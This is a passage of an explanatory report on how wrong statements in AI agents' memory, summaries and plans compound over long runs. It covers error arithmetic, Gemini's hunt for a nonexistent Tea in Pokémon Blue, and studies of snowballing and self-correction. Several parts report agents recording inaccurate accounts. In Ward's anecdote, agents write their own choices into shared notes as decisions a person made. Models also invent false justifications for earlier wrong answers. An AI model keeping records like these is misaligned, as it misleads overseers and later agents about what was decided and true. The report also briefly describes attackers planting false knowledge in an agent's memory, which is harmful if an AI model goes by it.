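# How errors compound in AI agents: wrong facts in memory, plans and requirements

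## How an agent carries a statement from one step to the next

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads text, chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result and repeats, sometimes hundreds of times before it returns anything to a person. People use agents to write and repair software and to work through large sets of documents. Long jobs produce more text than a model can usefully take in at once, so the agent writes notes, summaries and to-do lists for its own later use.

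Sometimes one of those notes is false, but later steps still start from it because it looks the same as a true one. The agent may then base a plan, a program or more notes on it, which is how errors in agents compound. With a chatbot, by contrast, any harm from a wrong answer comes when somebody reads it and acts on it.

In this report, the *context* is the text available to a model when it produces its next output. A *record* is any statement that an agent saves for later steps, whether in notes, a summary, a memory store or a plan.

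### The loop

The model in an agent keeps nothing between calls. Training sets its weights, which don't change while the agent works. At step 13, the model's only information about step 12 is therefore the text that the surrounding program has put in its context.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as printing a file. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the request and the output to the end of the prompt, and sends everything again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. When the user replies,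 the harness adds the reply to the end too, so the prompt for the next round still contains the earlier messages and tool calls.

So Codex resends the history every time. OpenAI's servers also let a request refer back to an earlier exchange, but Codex doesn't use this option, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to suit customers who do not let OpenAI store their data. To save money, the servers reuse computation from the previous request if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text. An edit near the top of the prompt would lose that saved computation, so the harness adds new text at the bottom where possible. If the working folder changes halfway through, Codex appends a message with the new folder and leaves the old message where it was. Bolin describes this only for settings, but the same incentive applies to the rest of the history. Until something trims the history,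 a false sentence from step 5 will normally still be there at step 50, with any correction somewhere below it.

### Four carriers

The harness automatically keeps a running history of what the user, the model and the tools contribute, and it sends the model the whole history at every step. Nothing goes missing at first, but as the history grows, models get worse at recalling particular items from it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this effect "context rot".

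In *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a worked guide for developers, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read eight synthetic review articles about organisms used in ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). By the end, its context held 335,279 tokens, of which 96.3 per cent were file contents and 1.7 per cent were the agent's own reasoning. One common way to free up space is for the harness to replace each old tool result, such as a file's contents, with a short placeholder and leave the rest of the history alone. This takes little compute and is often harmless, since the agent can open a file again, but the agent's remark about the file stays in the context after the contents are removed.

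Compaction goes further by replacing the history with a summary, which the harness has a model write once the history passes a set length. In the guide's test, the threshold was 180,000 tokens and the summary was about 2,783 tokens long. A script then searched the summary for six details and found all three that were central to the task, but none of the three that came from appendix tables.

This was one run, and the check was crude. The script matched strings of characters, so its search for "60", the percentage of human disease genes with a counterpart in fruit flies, would also have matched the fruit fly lifespan of 60 to 80 days that the guide gives elsewhere. The script also did not check the summary for false statements, which matter more for compounding errors. The log of the run is more informative than the score. After the compaction, the agent ran two keyword searches, which together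 added fewer than 200 tokens to its context, and then gave its final answer without reopening any of the eight documents.

The model normally writes the compaction summary itself, and so determines what all later steps have to work with. Anthropic's default instruction covers "the state, next steps, learnings etc." but not the evidence behind them, although a developer can replace it with a stricter one. It may also be hard to tell afterwards who wrote the summary. In the guide's short demonstration program, the summary returns to the context labelled as a user message, and only a heading identifies it as a summary. According to Bolin, Codex's compacted history now includes an encrypted item, so a person who suspects a mistake presumably cannot just read what the agent carried over.

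A long-term memory store keeps statements after a session ends. Anthropic's version is a folder of files that the model can view, create, edit, rename and delete through a tool. The model can write to the folder at any time, and an automatic instruction tells it to check the folder before doing anything else. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) says the company used to encourage people to save information with a keyboard shortcut, and that Claude now saves memories automatically. This is convenient, but it removes a point at which a person would have read the statement being saved.

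Memory entries often leave out the qualifications on a fact. Isabella He's guide contains an example, apparently by accident. One sample passage gives a median lifespan of four to six months for a particular laboratory strain of killifish, and 18 days for the worm *C. elegans* at 20°C. A later sample memory entry keeps both figures but drops the strain and the temperature. Neither half of the entry is false, but an agent that later worked with a different strain could not tell from the entry that the killifish figure might not apply.

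The plan or goal list is easy to overlook as a carrier, because its items do not look like statements. "Fetch the key from the cellar" is an instruction, yet it presupposes that there is a key and that it is in the cellar. The model usually writes the list, starting from what the user asked for, and reads it when it has to choose what to do next. The reasons tend to drop out. Codex has a built-in tool for updating the plan, with one field for the plan and another for an explanation, and only the plan is compulsory. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a to-do item can be pending, in progress or completed. No status covers an item that made no sense in the first place. (A written software requirement is a plan in this sense too.)

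Notes and summaries are still useful, because without them a long job stops when the context is full. Anthropic's engineers describe Claude keeping tallies over thousands of steps in a Pokémon game. After each reset, it read its own notes and continued hours of in-game training. The same kind of note-keeping went wrong with another model in a different Pokémon game.

### The Tea in Pokémon Blue

In 2025, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, a Game Boy adventure game, using a harness built by Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google. Google described the results in its technical report on the model, and Breunig's *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* highlighted the episode soon afterwards.

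The harness gave the model a screenshot and text drawn from the game's memory, then turned the model's answers into button presses. Every 100 turns a summary replaced the running history, and every 1,000 turns the harness compressed the existing summaries again. The model also kept a list of three main goals and several lesser ones. Every 25 turns a second copy of Gemini, prompted to act as a critic, read the same context and tried to point out hallucinations and other mistakes. A map of the places already visited was updated automatically from the game's data, so the map, at least, did not depend on what the model wrote.

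In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys him a drink from a vending machine. In FireRed and LeafGreen, later remakes of the game, he wants a special item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. While playing Pokémon Blue, Gemini concluded at several points that it needed the Tea to get past, and it spent what Google's team called "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to hand it over. Breunig attributes the mistake to game walkthroughs in the model's training data. If that is right, Gemini applied a fact about the remakes to Pokémon Blue.

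Google's team called the general problem "context poisoning". Misinformation about the state of the game gets into many parts of the context, including the goals and the summary, and can take a very long time to undo. The model then pursues impossible or irrelevant goals. In one example, it proposed walking into a house and back out in case a guard had moved in the meantime. In another, it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint instead of trying to walk out. Letting them all faint costs half the player's money and sends the player back to the nearest Pokémon Center.

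It is not certain exactly how the Tea persisted. Breunig's explanation is that the model fixated on a hallucination once it was on the goal list. Google's account also blames goal-setting for such fixations and gives the Tea as one of several examples, but it doesn't reproduce a goal list with the Tea on it or count how often this happened. The explanation is still plausible, partly because a failed search doesn't contradict the goal "find the Tea". The agent may simply not have found it yet, so a summary that accurately reported the failures could still leave the goal in place.

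The critic was of limited help. Google's team names it as a second source of the fixations, alongside goal-setting. The critic was given the same context as the player and used the same model, which makes this less surprising.

Gemini's prompt for a second run included instructions to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it already knew about the game. This seems to have partly worked, since several hallucinations from other games did not come back. It may also have kept the model from using some helpful knowledge. The new prompt addressed the source of the false statement but gave the model no way to find one already in the goals or the summary.

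### What counts as a wrong record

A *wrong record* is any false record, no matter who or what caused the error. For example, a goal list contains a wrong record if it tells the player to find the Tea. Several related problems overlap with this one.

A hallucination, in the usual sense, is a fluent false statement that a model produces. It becomes a wrong record only if the agent saves it. If Gemini had once written that the guard wanted Tea, and neither the goals nor the next summary had repeated it, the sentence would have disappeared from the running history within 100 turns.

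A forgotten fact is a true statement that is no longer in the context, or one that is still there but that the model fails to use. An agent that finds a fact missing may look it up, but if a wrong record is there instead, the agent has no particular reason to look.

A fact in the agent's records can also go out of date. "All tests pass" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, after somebody has changed the code. Later steps will then read it in the same way as any other wrong record. A date next to the entry would give some warning that it may be outdated, but wouldn't help with an entry that was wrong from the start.

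Finally, a false statement can come from an attacker who deliberately gets it into an agent's memory or context. The resulting record may be word for word the same as one the agent wrote by mistake, in which case an agent reading it at a later step can't tell from the wording which it is.

### Poisoning by accident and by attack

Google's team used "poisoning" for something accidental, but in computer security the word normally implies an attacker. People who read both literatures can easily mistake a finding about attacks for one about accidents, or the reverse.

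OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its ranked lists of software weaknesses, keeps the two further apart. In December 2025 OWASP (2025) published a list of the ten most critical security risks for agents, drawn up with more than 100 specialists. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, lists "Memory & Context Poisoning" and "Cascading Failures" as separate entries. Sotiropoulos (2026) defines each in one line in a set of slides, *Agentic Security*. Poisoning starts with adversaries who plant false knowledge in an agent's memory, its context or the document stores it draws on. A cascading failure starts with "a single fault or malicious event" that spreads across connected agents, doing more harm as it spreads. Poisoning therefore requires an adversary, while a cascading failure is defined by how the error spreads, whatever caused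 it.

The example on the slides makes the point well. A monitoring agent takes harmless network traffic for the start of a coordinated attack. The alert may be a hallucination, or someone may have injected it. Other agents accept it as authoritative and work through their automatic responses, shutting down systems and cutting off parts of the network, although there is no threat. The damage is the same in both cases. (The slides are not perfectly tidy about this: the explanation under "Cascading Failures" repeats the sentence about attackers from the poisoning entry, even though the definition and the example both allow for an honest mistake.)

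The Tea fits neither entry well. No adversary was involved, so it wasn't poisoning in OWASP's sense. The definition of a cascading failure refers to connected agents, and Zhang's set-up was essentially one player with a critic and a couple of helper tools. OWASP's list covers security risks, so it is understandable that an accidental wrong record inside a single agent has no clear place in it. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) is broader and separates security failures from safety failures. Security failures involve a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, as when a threat actor alters what the system is trying to do. Safety failures concern the responsible use of AI, often harm users or society, and need no attacker. The taxonomy counts hallucinations among the problems that earlier AI systems already had.

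The cause of an error matters most when choosing defences. Sotiropoulos recommends isolating and encrypting an agent's memory, validating entries before storage, and never letting outside data in unchecked. Isolation and encryption keep outsiders out, but they don't prevent the agent from writing a false sentence into its own notes, which it has permission to do. Validation could catch such a sentence if the validator had something to check it against besides the agent's own context, which Zhang's critic did not have.

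## The arithmetic of repeated slips and of one reused error

The damage from wrong records depends on how often an agent writes them and how long each one lasts. People call both problems "compounding", but the arithmetic differs. In the first, every step carries a fresh risk of error, so a long run is unlikely to be error-free. In the second, the agent errs once and later steps keep using the result. Gemini's hunt for the Tea was mostly the second kind, since hours of play followed from one false belief.

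### A fresh risk at every step

Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The probability that a run of n steps contains no error is then

(1 − ε)^n

If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of error (ε = 0.01), about 39 per cent of 50-step runs contain at least one error. With 500 steps, more than 99 per cent do.

Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, used this formula to argue that language models are "doomed". LeCun, who was then at Meta, repeated the verdict in September 2025, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported. His target is autoregressive models, which produce one token at a time and choose each in light of the tokens before it. The argument needs four premises:

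1. All possible sequences of tokens form a tree, and the correct answers form a smaller tree inside it.
2. Each new token has some probability e of leaving the smaller tree.
3. This probability is the same at every token, whatever came before.
4. An answer that has left the smaller tree never returns to it.

An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially towards zero as n grows. LeCun says, in posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether the premises describe real systems, especially ones that check their output as they go.

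The fourth premise depends on what counts as an error. In the tree picture, a token leaves the tree of correct answers only if no continuation could still produce a correct answer. If a model writes 17 and then changes it to 19, it never left the tree, provided the reader accepts a corrected answer. On this reading, e covers only the slips that the model fails to repair, and it may be much smaller than the rate of all slips. If e covers every slip, the fourth premise fails whenever a model corrects itself. Many slips, such as an odd choice of synonym, don't make an answer wrong at all.

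Some theorists still assume that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that adding more text to two sequences never brings them closer together, which explicitly rules out later tokens undoing an earlier error. That is a reasonable simplification for a proof, but it leaves out the possibility of correction, which determines how much harm a wrong record causes.

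Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in an interview, but the argument mostly doesn't need it. Let e_t be the probability that token t leaves the tree, given that all earlier tokens stayed inside. The probability of a correct answer is then exactly (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2)…(1 − e_n), whether or not errors are independent. This product still decays exponentially if e_t never drops below some fixed level above zero, but not if e_t falls fast enough as the text grows.

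Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that for most tokens it does fall. They separate k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, which grammar and the preceding text largely determine. Their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_non, the error rate of the ordinary tokens, approaches zero as context accumulates. The difference can be large. For 1,000 tokens with a uniform error rate of 1 per cent, the simple formula gives a 0.004 per cent chance of a correct answer. If only 90 of those tokens carry the 1 per cent risk and the others carry none, the chance is about 40 per cent.

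However, the decay avoids being exponential only if k grows more slowly than n, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. The measurement they rely on found that about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text are key. If that share stays constant, k grows in proportion to n and the decay is still exponential, only slower. They describe their preprint as a synthesis, and nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

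### One error, used again and again

Now suppose that a wrong record is already in the context and that m steps remain. Each step relies on the record while it is there. With probability r, the step also repairs it, so that later steps are free of it. The record certainly affects the first of these steps. It affects the second only if the first didn't repair it, which has probability 1 − r, and the third with probability (1 − r)^2. Adding these up gives the expected number of affected steps:

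1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + … + (1 − r)^(m−1) = (1 − (1 − r)^m) / r

With m = 40 and r = 0.05, one wrong record affects about 17 steps. With r = 0.5, it affects about 2. If r is zero, it affects all 40. For any r above zero, the formula approaches 1/r in a very long run, so the number of affected steps no longer depends on the length of the run.

The table below combines the two calculations for a run of 50 steps in which each step writes a wrong record with probability ε. It shows the total number of later steps that those records affect. A step counts twice if two wrong records affect it.

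| Error rate (ε) | Repair rate (r) | Runs with at least one error | Average affected steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 6.3 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 3.2 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 4.0 |
| 1% | 50% | 39% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 92% | 4.8 |

Halving the error rate helps a little more than doubling the repair rate, but repair can matter more because there may be more room to improve it. An agent that errs in 1 step out of 100 is already fairly careful, whereas a repair rate of 5 per cent could in principle rise tenfold. Without better repair, the agent would have to err in only about 1 step out of 650 to get the same benefit. The agent in the last row makes five times as many errors as the agent in the first row, and nearly all its runs contain an error, yet its errors affect fewer steps.

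Repair also changes long-run accuracy. Suppose a fact in an agent's notes goes from right to wrong with probability ε at each step, and from wrong to right with probability r. Over many steps, the probability that the fact is right settles at r/(r + ε), whereas in LeCun's argument it decays exponentially because errors are permanent. For ε = 0.01, it settles at 83 per cent if r = 0.05 and 98 per cent if r = 0.5. The formula describes only the notes, and correcting a note does not undo what the agent did while the note was wrong, such as emailing a customer.

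All of this rests on the strong assumptions that every later step uses the record and that each affected step is equally bad. It also assumes that a repair removes everything the agent built on the wrong record, and that the agent never makes a true record false by trying to repair it. Finally, it assumes that the wrong record doesn't produce new wrong records, although this can happen in a memory store.

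The assumption of a constant r may be the most misleading. Suppose that half of all wrong records have a repair rate of 0.5 and that agents never repair the other half. The average repair rate is 0.25, for which the formula predicts 4 affected steps out of 40. The true average is 21, because the records that are never repaired account for almost all the affected steps. A good average repair rate is therefore only weakly reassuring if the agent can hardly detect some kinds of error. Repair may also become less likely over time, as summaries drop the evidence that the record is wrong.

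### The same problem in imitation learning

Researchers in robotics and machine learning studied the second kind of compounding well before today's language models. In imitation learning, a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step, its performance over H steps can fall short of the expert's by an amount proportional to εH², up to a maximum of H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why. The learner makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and if it cannot recover, it also fails at every remaining step.

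For 50 steps and ε = 0.01, that comes to about 11 lost steps on average. If the learner could recover immediately after each error, it would lose half a step on average.

According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), a mistake can take a learner imitating an expert into situations the expert never encountered, so the learner has no examples to follow. The paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and uses the answers as training data. The paper tests DAgger on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

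The benefit depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews later theory in which an expert can recover from any single mistake with a loss of at most μ. Under this condition, the factor H² becomes μH, so the bound grows linearly with H instead of quadratically, and μ plays roughly the same role as 1/r in the repair formula. Without such a condition, DAgger's worst-case guarantee is no better than that of plain copying. These results are upper bounds for learners that copy an expert, so they don't predict how often a language model will make mistakes.

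### Whether old errors cause new ones

The formulas so far treat ε as fixed, but a model might become more error-prone after seeing its own mistakes. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggested this after finding that models often got the last digit of an answer wrong when they generated the whole number, but did better when given the correct earlier digits. On this view, a model that has produced wrong digits may treat them as a pattern to continue.

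*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with a deliberately simple task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

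To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that a longer context lowers accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

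Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the pattern in the text. It may also have helped that the context no longer included reasoning from earlier turns. The reasoning the researchers inspected never referred back to earlier answers.

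The experiment counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. A reasoning model could therefore make one mistake at turn 1, score perfectly on the next 99 turns and finish with the wrong total. Reasoning removed the additional errors, but the result doesn't show that the models would correct an earlier one.

The researchers came closer to testing repair by telling models to check the previous total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks then used up the context window and led to a sharper collapse in performance. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped more, at least for Gemma 3 12B, because the model saw fewer of its old mistakes. That works for a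 running sum because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs, but an agent that has to remember a customer's requirements from two days ago can't discard them.

Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping). Their categories included overly long plans and misjudged progress, and the researchers didn't compare these failures with runs of the same tasks after a clean history. The percentages show that the pattern is common among failures, but not that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

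A later preprint, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), gives a formula for self-conditioning. If the error rate is q after a correct history and each earlier error adds a constant c to it, the error rate at step t is approximately q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 1 per cent and c = 0.05, the rate reaches about 11 per cent by step 50. These values are only illustrative, because the preprint doesn't fit q or c to data. Its retry experiments don't record failures at individual steps, so they can't be used to test the formula.

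Self-conditioning doesn't change the share of runs that are free of errors, because a model can't condition on its own mistakes before it has made one. With q = 1 per cent, about 61 per cent of 50-step runs have no errors, whatever the value of c. Self-conditioning makes only the remaining runs worse, so a benchmark that counts only perfect runs would miss the effect.

### What success on long tasks reveals

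The exponential formula predicts how success should fall as tasks get longer, and the best-known data on this come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not by how long the agent runs. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimating its horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure".

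A horizon of 16 hours weakens the claim that long outputs are doomed, but it doesn't refute the formula, because any success rate at a single length is compatible with some error rate. A 50 per cent chance of success over 16 hours corresponds to a failure risk of about 4 per cent per hour of human work. Sinha and colleagues work out the general relation between error rate and horizon under LeCun's assumptions. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has a 50 per cent horizon of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right has a horizon of 693. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the horizon. LeCun's concession that training can make e smaller has therefore turned out to be important. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

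A better test is how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the error rate is constant, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded on 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Squaring 46 per cent gives a prediction of 21 per cent for the longer tasks. The same calculation for March gives 5 per cent, while the actual figure was 13 per cent.

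So success fell more slowly than the formula predicts. Agents may have repaired some of their errors, but the same pattern would appear without repair if some tasks were much easier than others. Even if each task followed the formula, the easy ones would keep the average up at longer lengths. The difficulty of OpenAI's tasks did vary, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing code for serving models.

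The time a task takes people is also a poor substitute for the number of steps in it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take 2 minutes. If the error rate per minute were constant, a model that succeeded on 90 per cent of the 2-minute tasks would succeed on only about 21 per cent of the 30-minute ones.

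Comparing repeated attempts at the same task is more revealing, and METR normally runs each task six times. If an agent had an even chance on every task and failed only through fresh random slips, all six attempts would agree on about 3 per cent of tasks. METR reports that on tasks near its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Most of these failures were therefore not bad luck. The model may have lacked a necessary skill, or it may have made the same false assumption every time, as Gemini could have done with the Tea. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

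Success rates also can't be used to work out how often an agent repairs its slips. An agent with an even chance of finishing a 1,000-step task might make a fatal slip in about 0.07 per cent of steps and never repair one, or it might slip in 1.4 per cent of steps and repair 95 per cent of those slips. METR's description of its tasks gives some support to both possibilities. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, which is hard to do without correcting mistakes along the way. But METR also says that agents often write code in one go that a person would write in several attempts.

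The repairs agents make on such tasks may be weak evidence about how they handle wrong records. METR's tasks are well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, and a crashing program is hard to overlook, whereas a false sentence in a summary produces no error message. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons are far shorter on real, messier work than on benchmarks. METR has likewise found that agents do worse on messier tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time would hardly change.

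Measuring r directly requires a different kind of experiment. Researchers plant a false statement at a known step and record whether the agent removes it and, if so, how many steps later.

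## Why a model keeps to what it has already written

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers introduced an error into a model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. In 27 per cent of the continuations, the model corrected the error unprompted. Other continuations reached the right answer without mentioning the error, or carried it through to a wrong answer. Those that ended in a wrong answer reused more words from the planted text, so they had apparently built on it rather than failed for an unrelated reason.

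Models sometimes repair an error already in the text, but they often don't, even when it is only a few lines up. This is partly because of how models produce text, but it also depends on what an agent's notes leave out and how much effort a check would take.

### Agreement with earlier text

Language models learn to continue text by training on ordinary writing, in which later sentences mostly agree with earlier ones. An article that gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened doesn't usually give 1941 two paragraphs later. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to write text that agrees with an earlier statement, even if that statement is false.

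A language model *snowballs* when it makes further false claims to stay consistent with an earlier one. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with ChatGPT and GPT-4, using three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The models had to say whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. The questions were too hard to answer in a single step, but both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95 per cent of the time. ChatGPT was right on about 40 per cent of the questions and GPT-4 on about 17 per cent.

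After giving a wrong answer, the models always tried to justify it. GPT-4, for example, claimed that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745 (which is actually 9,685). Zhang and colleagues then asked about each false justification in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. The models had therefore made many claims that they could reject when asked about them separately. These rates may somewhat overstate the models' ability to identify their errors, because the correct reply to most of the follow-up questions was "no", and a model that tended to say "no" would have scored well.

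Asking the models to think step by step made them much more accurate, and they made no errors on the senator questions. But when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained snowballed claims about 95 per cent of the time. Both models are long out of date, and current models usually reason before they answer, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

Models can also commit too early over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing a function or a database query, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The 15 models performed on average 39 per cent worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message reduced performance by only about 5 per cent, so rewording the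 instructions explains little of the drop.

Laban and colleagues found that the models filled gaps with assumptions, proposed complete solutions too early and then relied too heavily on those solutions when the missing details arrived. The models' best runs were only moderately worse than before, but the gap between the best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. We would expect this if the result depended heavily on an early guess. An agent that writes a plan before reading the relevant files is in a similar position.

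### Errors in the model's own turn

Chat models receive text divided into turns, each labeled as the user's or the model's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether this label affects whether a model corrects an error, by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. One of the simplest errors was the statement that 1 + 1 = 3.

Tsui measures the difference as

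blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's turn)

A blind spot of 0 per cent means that the label makes no difference, and 100 per cent means that the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. The average was 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that did not reason at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

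Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used to train chat models, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. In the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the median example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets written by reasoning models, the median was 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training one small model on 5,306 examples from the first of these sets cut its blind spot by 76 per cent. Even without further training, adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent. The models could evidently find many of these errors, but usually continued past them unless something in the text prompted them to check.

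However, the headline figure comes from planted errors. When Tsui put models' own real mistakes in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that a model could have caught in its own output. The rest may be errors that the model couldn't recognise whether they were presented as its own or as the user's. Zhang and colleagues' much higher rates are probably partly due to their follow-up questions, which directed the model to the false claim.

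The label on an agent's notes can be misleading about who wrote them. Isabella He's demonstration program gave the model's own summary back to it as a user message. Tsui's results suggest that this might make the model more willing to correct a faulty sum in the summary, although Tsui did not test summaries. The user label could also give the model's own assumptions the authority of a user's instructions.

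### Guesses that lose their hedges

Suppose an agent is investigating a program that keeps timing out. In its reasoning, it writes that the cache is probably to blame, but that it has read only one log. It then saves the note "Timeouts caused by cache." Anyone shortening a text is likely to cut the "probably" and the remark about the log first, because the sentence still makes sense without them and looks more useful. The killifish entry lost its strain and temperature in much the same way.

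An agent that reads the note later can't tell from it how doubtful the claim was. If a plan rests on three such notes, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 34 per cent. An agent that reads them as facts has no reason to test any of them before it starts work.

This argument rests on how notes work, not on a measured rate, but there is some evidence that a written hedge affects what a model does next. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), researchers inserted confidence levels, written as percentages, into the reasoning of four open models. Low confidence levels steered the models away from wrong paths. The study covered reasoning within a single answer, but if the same holds for notes, dropping a hedge removes information that later steps could have used.

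### The decision Philip Ward never made

Notes can also be wrong about who made a claim. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Ward (2026) describes working with several software agents that share a store of documents for future agents to read. While watching one agent's reasoning, he saw a line close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." He had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. When he stopped the agent and told it so, it wasn't sure where the line had come from, but it corrected the document and carried on as he wished. Ward concludes that an earlier agent had put the decision in the document.

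This has happened to Ward a few times. He thinks it comes from agents' tendency, harmless in itself, to describe joint work with phrases such as "we decided" or "you approved". A model's own choice can then be recorded as a person's. According to Ward, later agents stop questioning the decision, even when it is clearly bad, because their training has taught them to defer to people.

His account is an anecdote told partly from memory, and he didn't compare how agents treat the same decision with and without his name on it. He noticed this case only because he happened to be reading, so he can't say how many others he missed. The cause he suggests is plausible, though. Laban and colleagues found that longer replies contained more assumptions, which could lead a model to confuse its own assumptions with what the user had asked for.

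Ward's experience seems to contradict Tsui's finding that models correct a user's errors more readily than their own. The difference may be that a model can recalculate a sum whoever wrote it, but can't tell from the sentence "Phil decided this" whether Phil did. A human name on a note can also be useful when it is accurate, because Ward says he sometimes wants future agents to leave a settled question alone.

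### Checking takes steps

An agent could catch errors in its notes by checking them against the original files or asking the user. But a request to fix a bug doesn't include an instruction to check old notes, and every check takes time and adds text to the context. In He's test, for instance, the agent finished the job after compaction without reopening any documents.

Skipping a check can be sensible. A two-step check isn't worth making if the note has a 1 per cent chance of being false and a false note would waste 50 steps, because the check saves only half a step on average. If the chance is 10 per cent, the check saves five steps on average and is worth making. Once the hedge has been dropped from the note, the agent can't tell which case it is in. The calculation also leaves out damage that extra steps can't undo, such as deleting the wrong customer's data.

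### Whether larger models snowball faster

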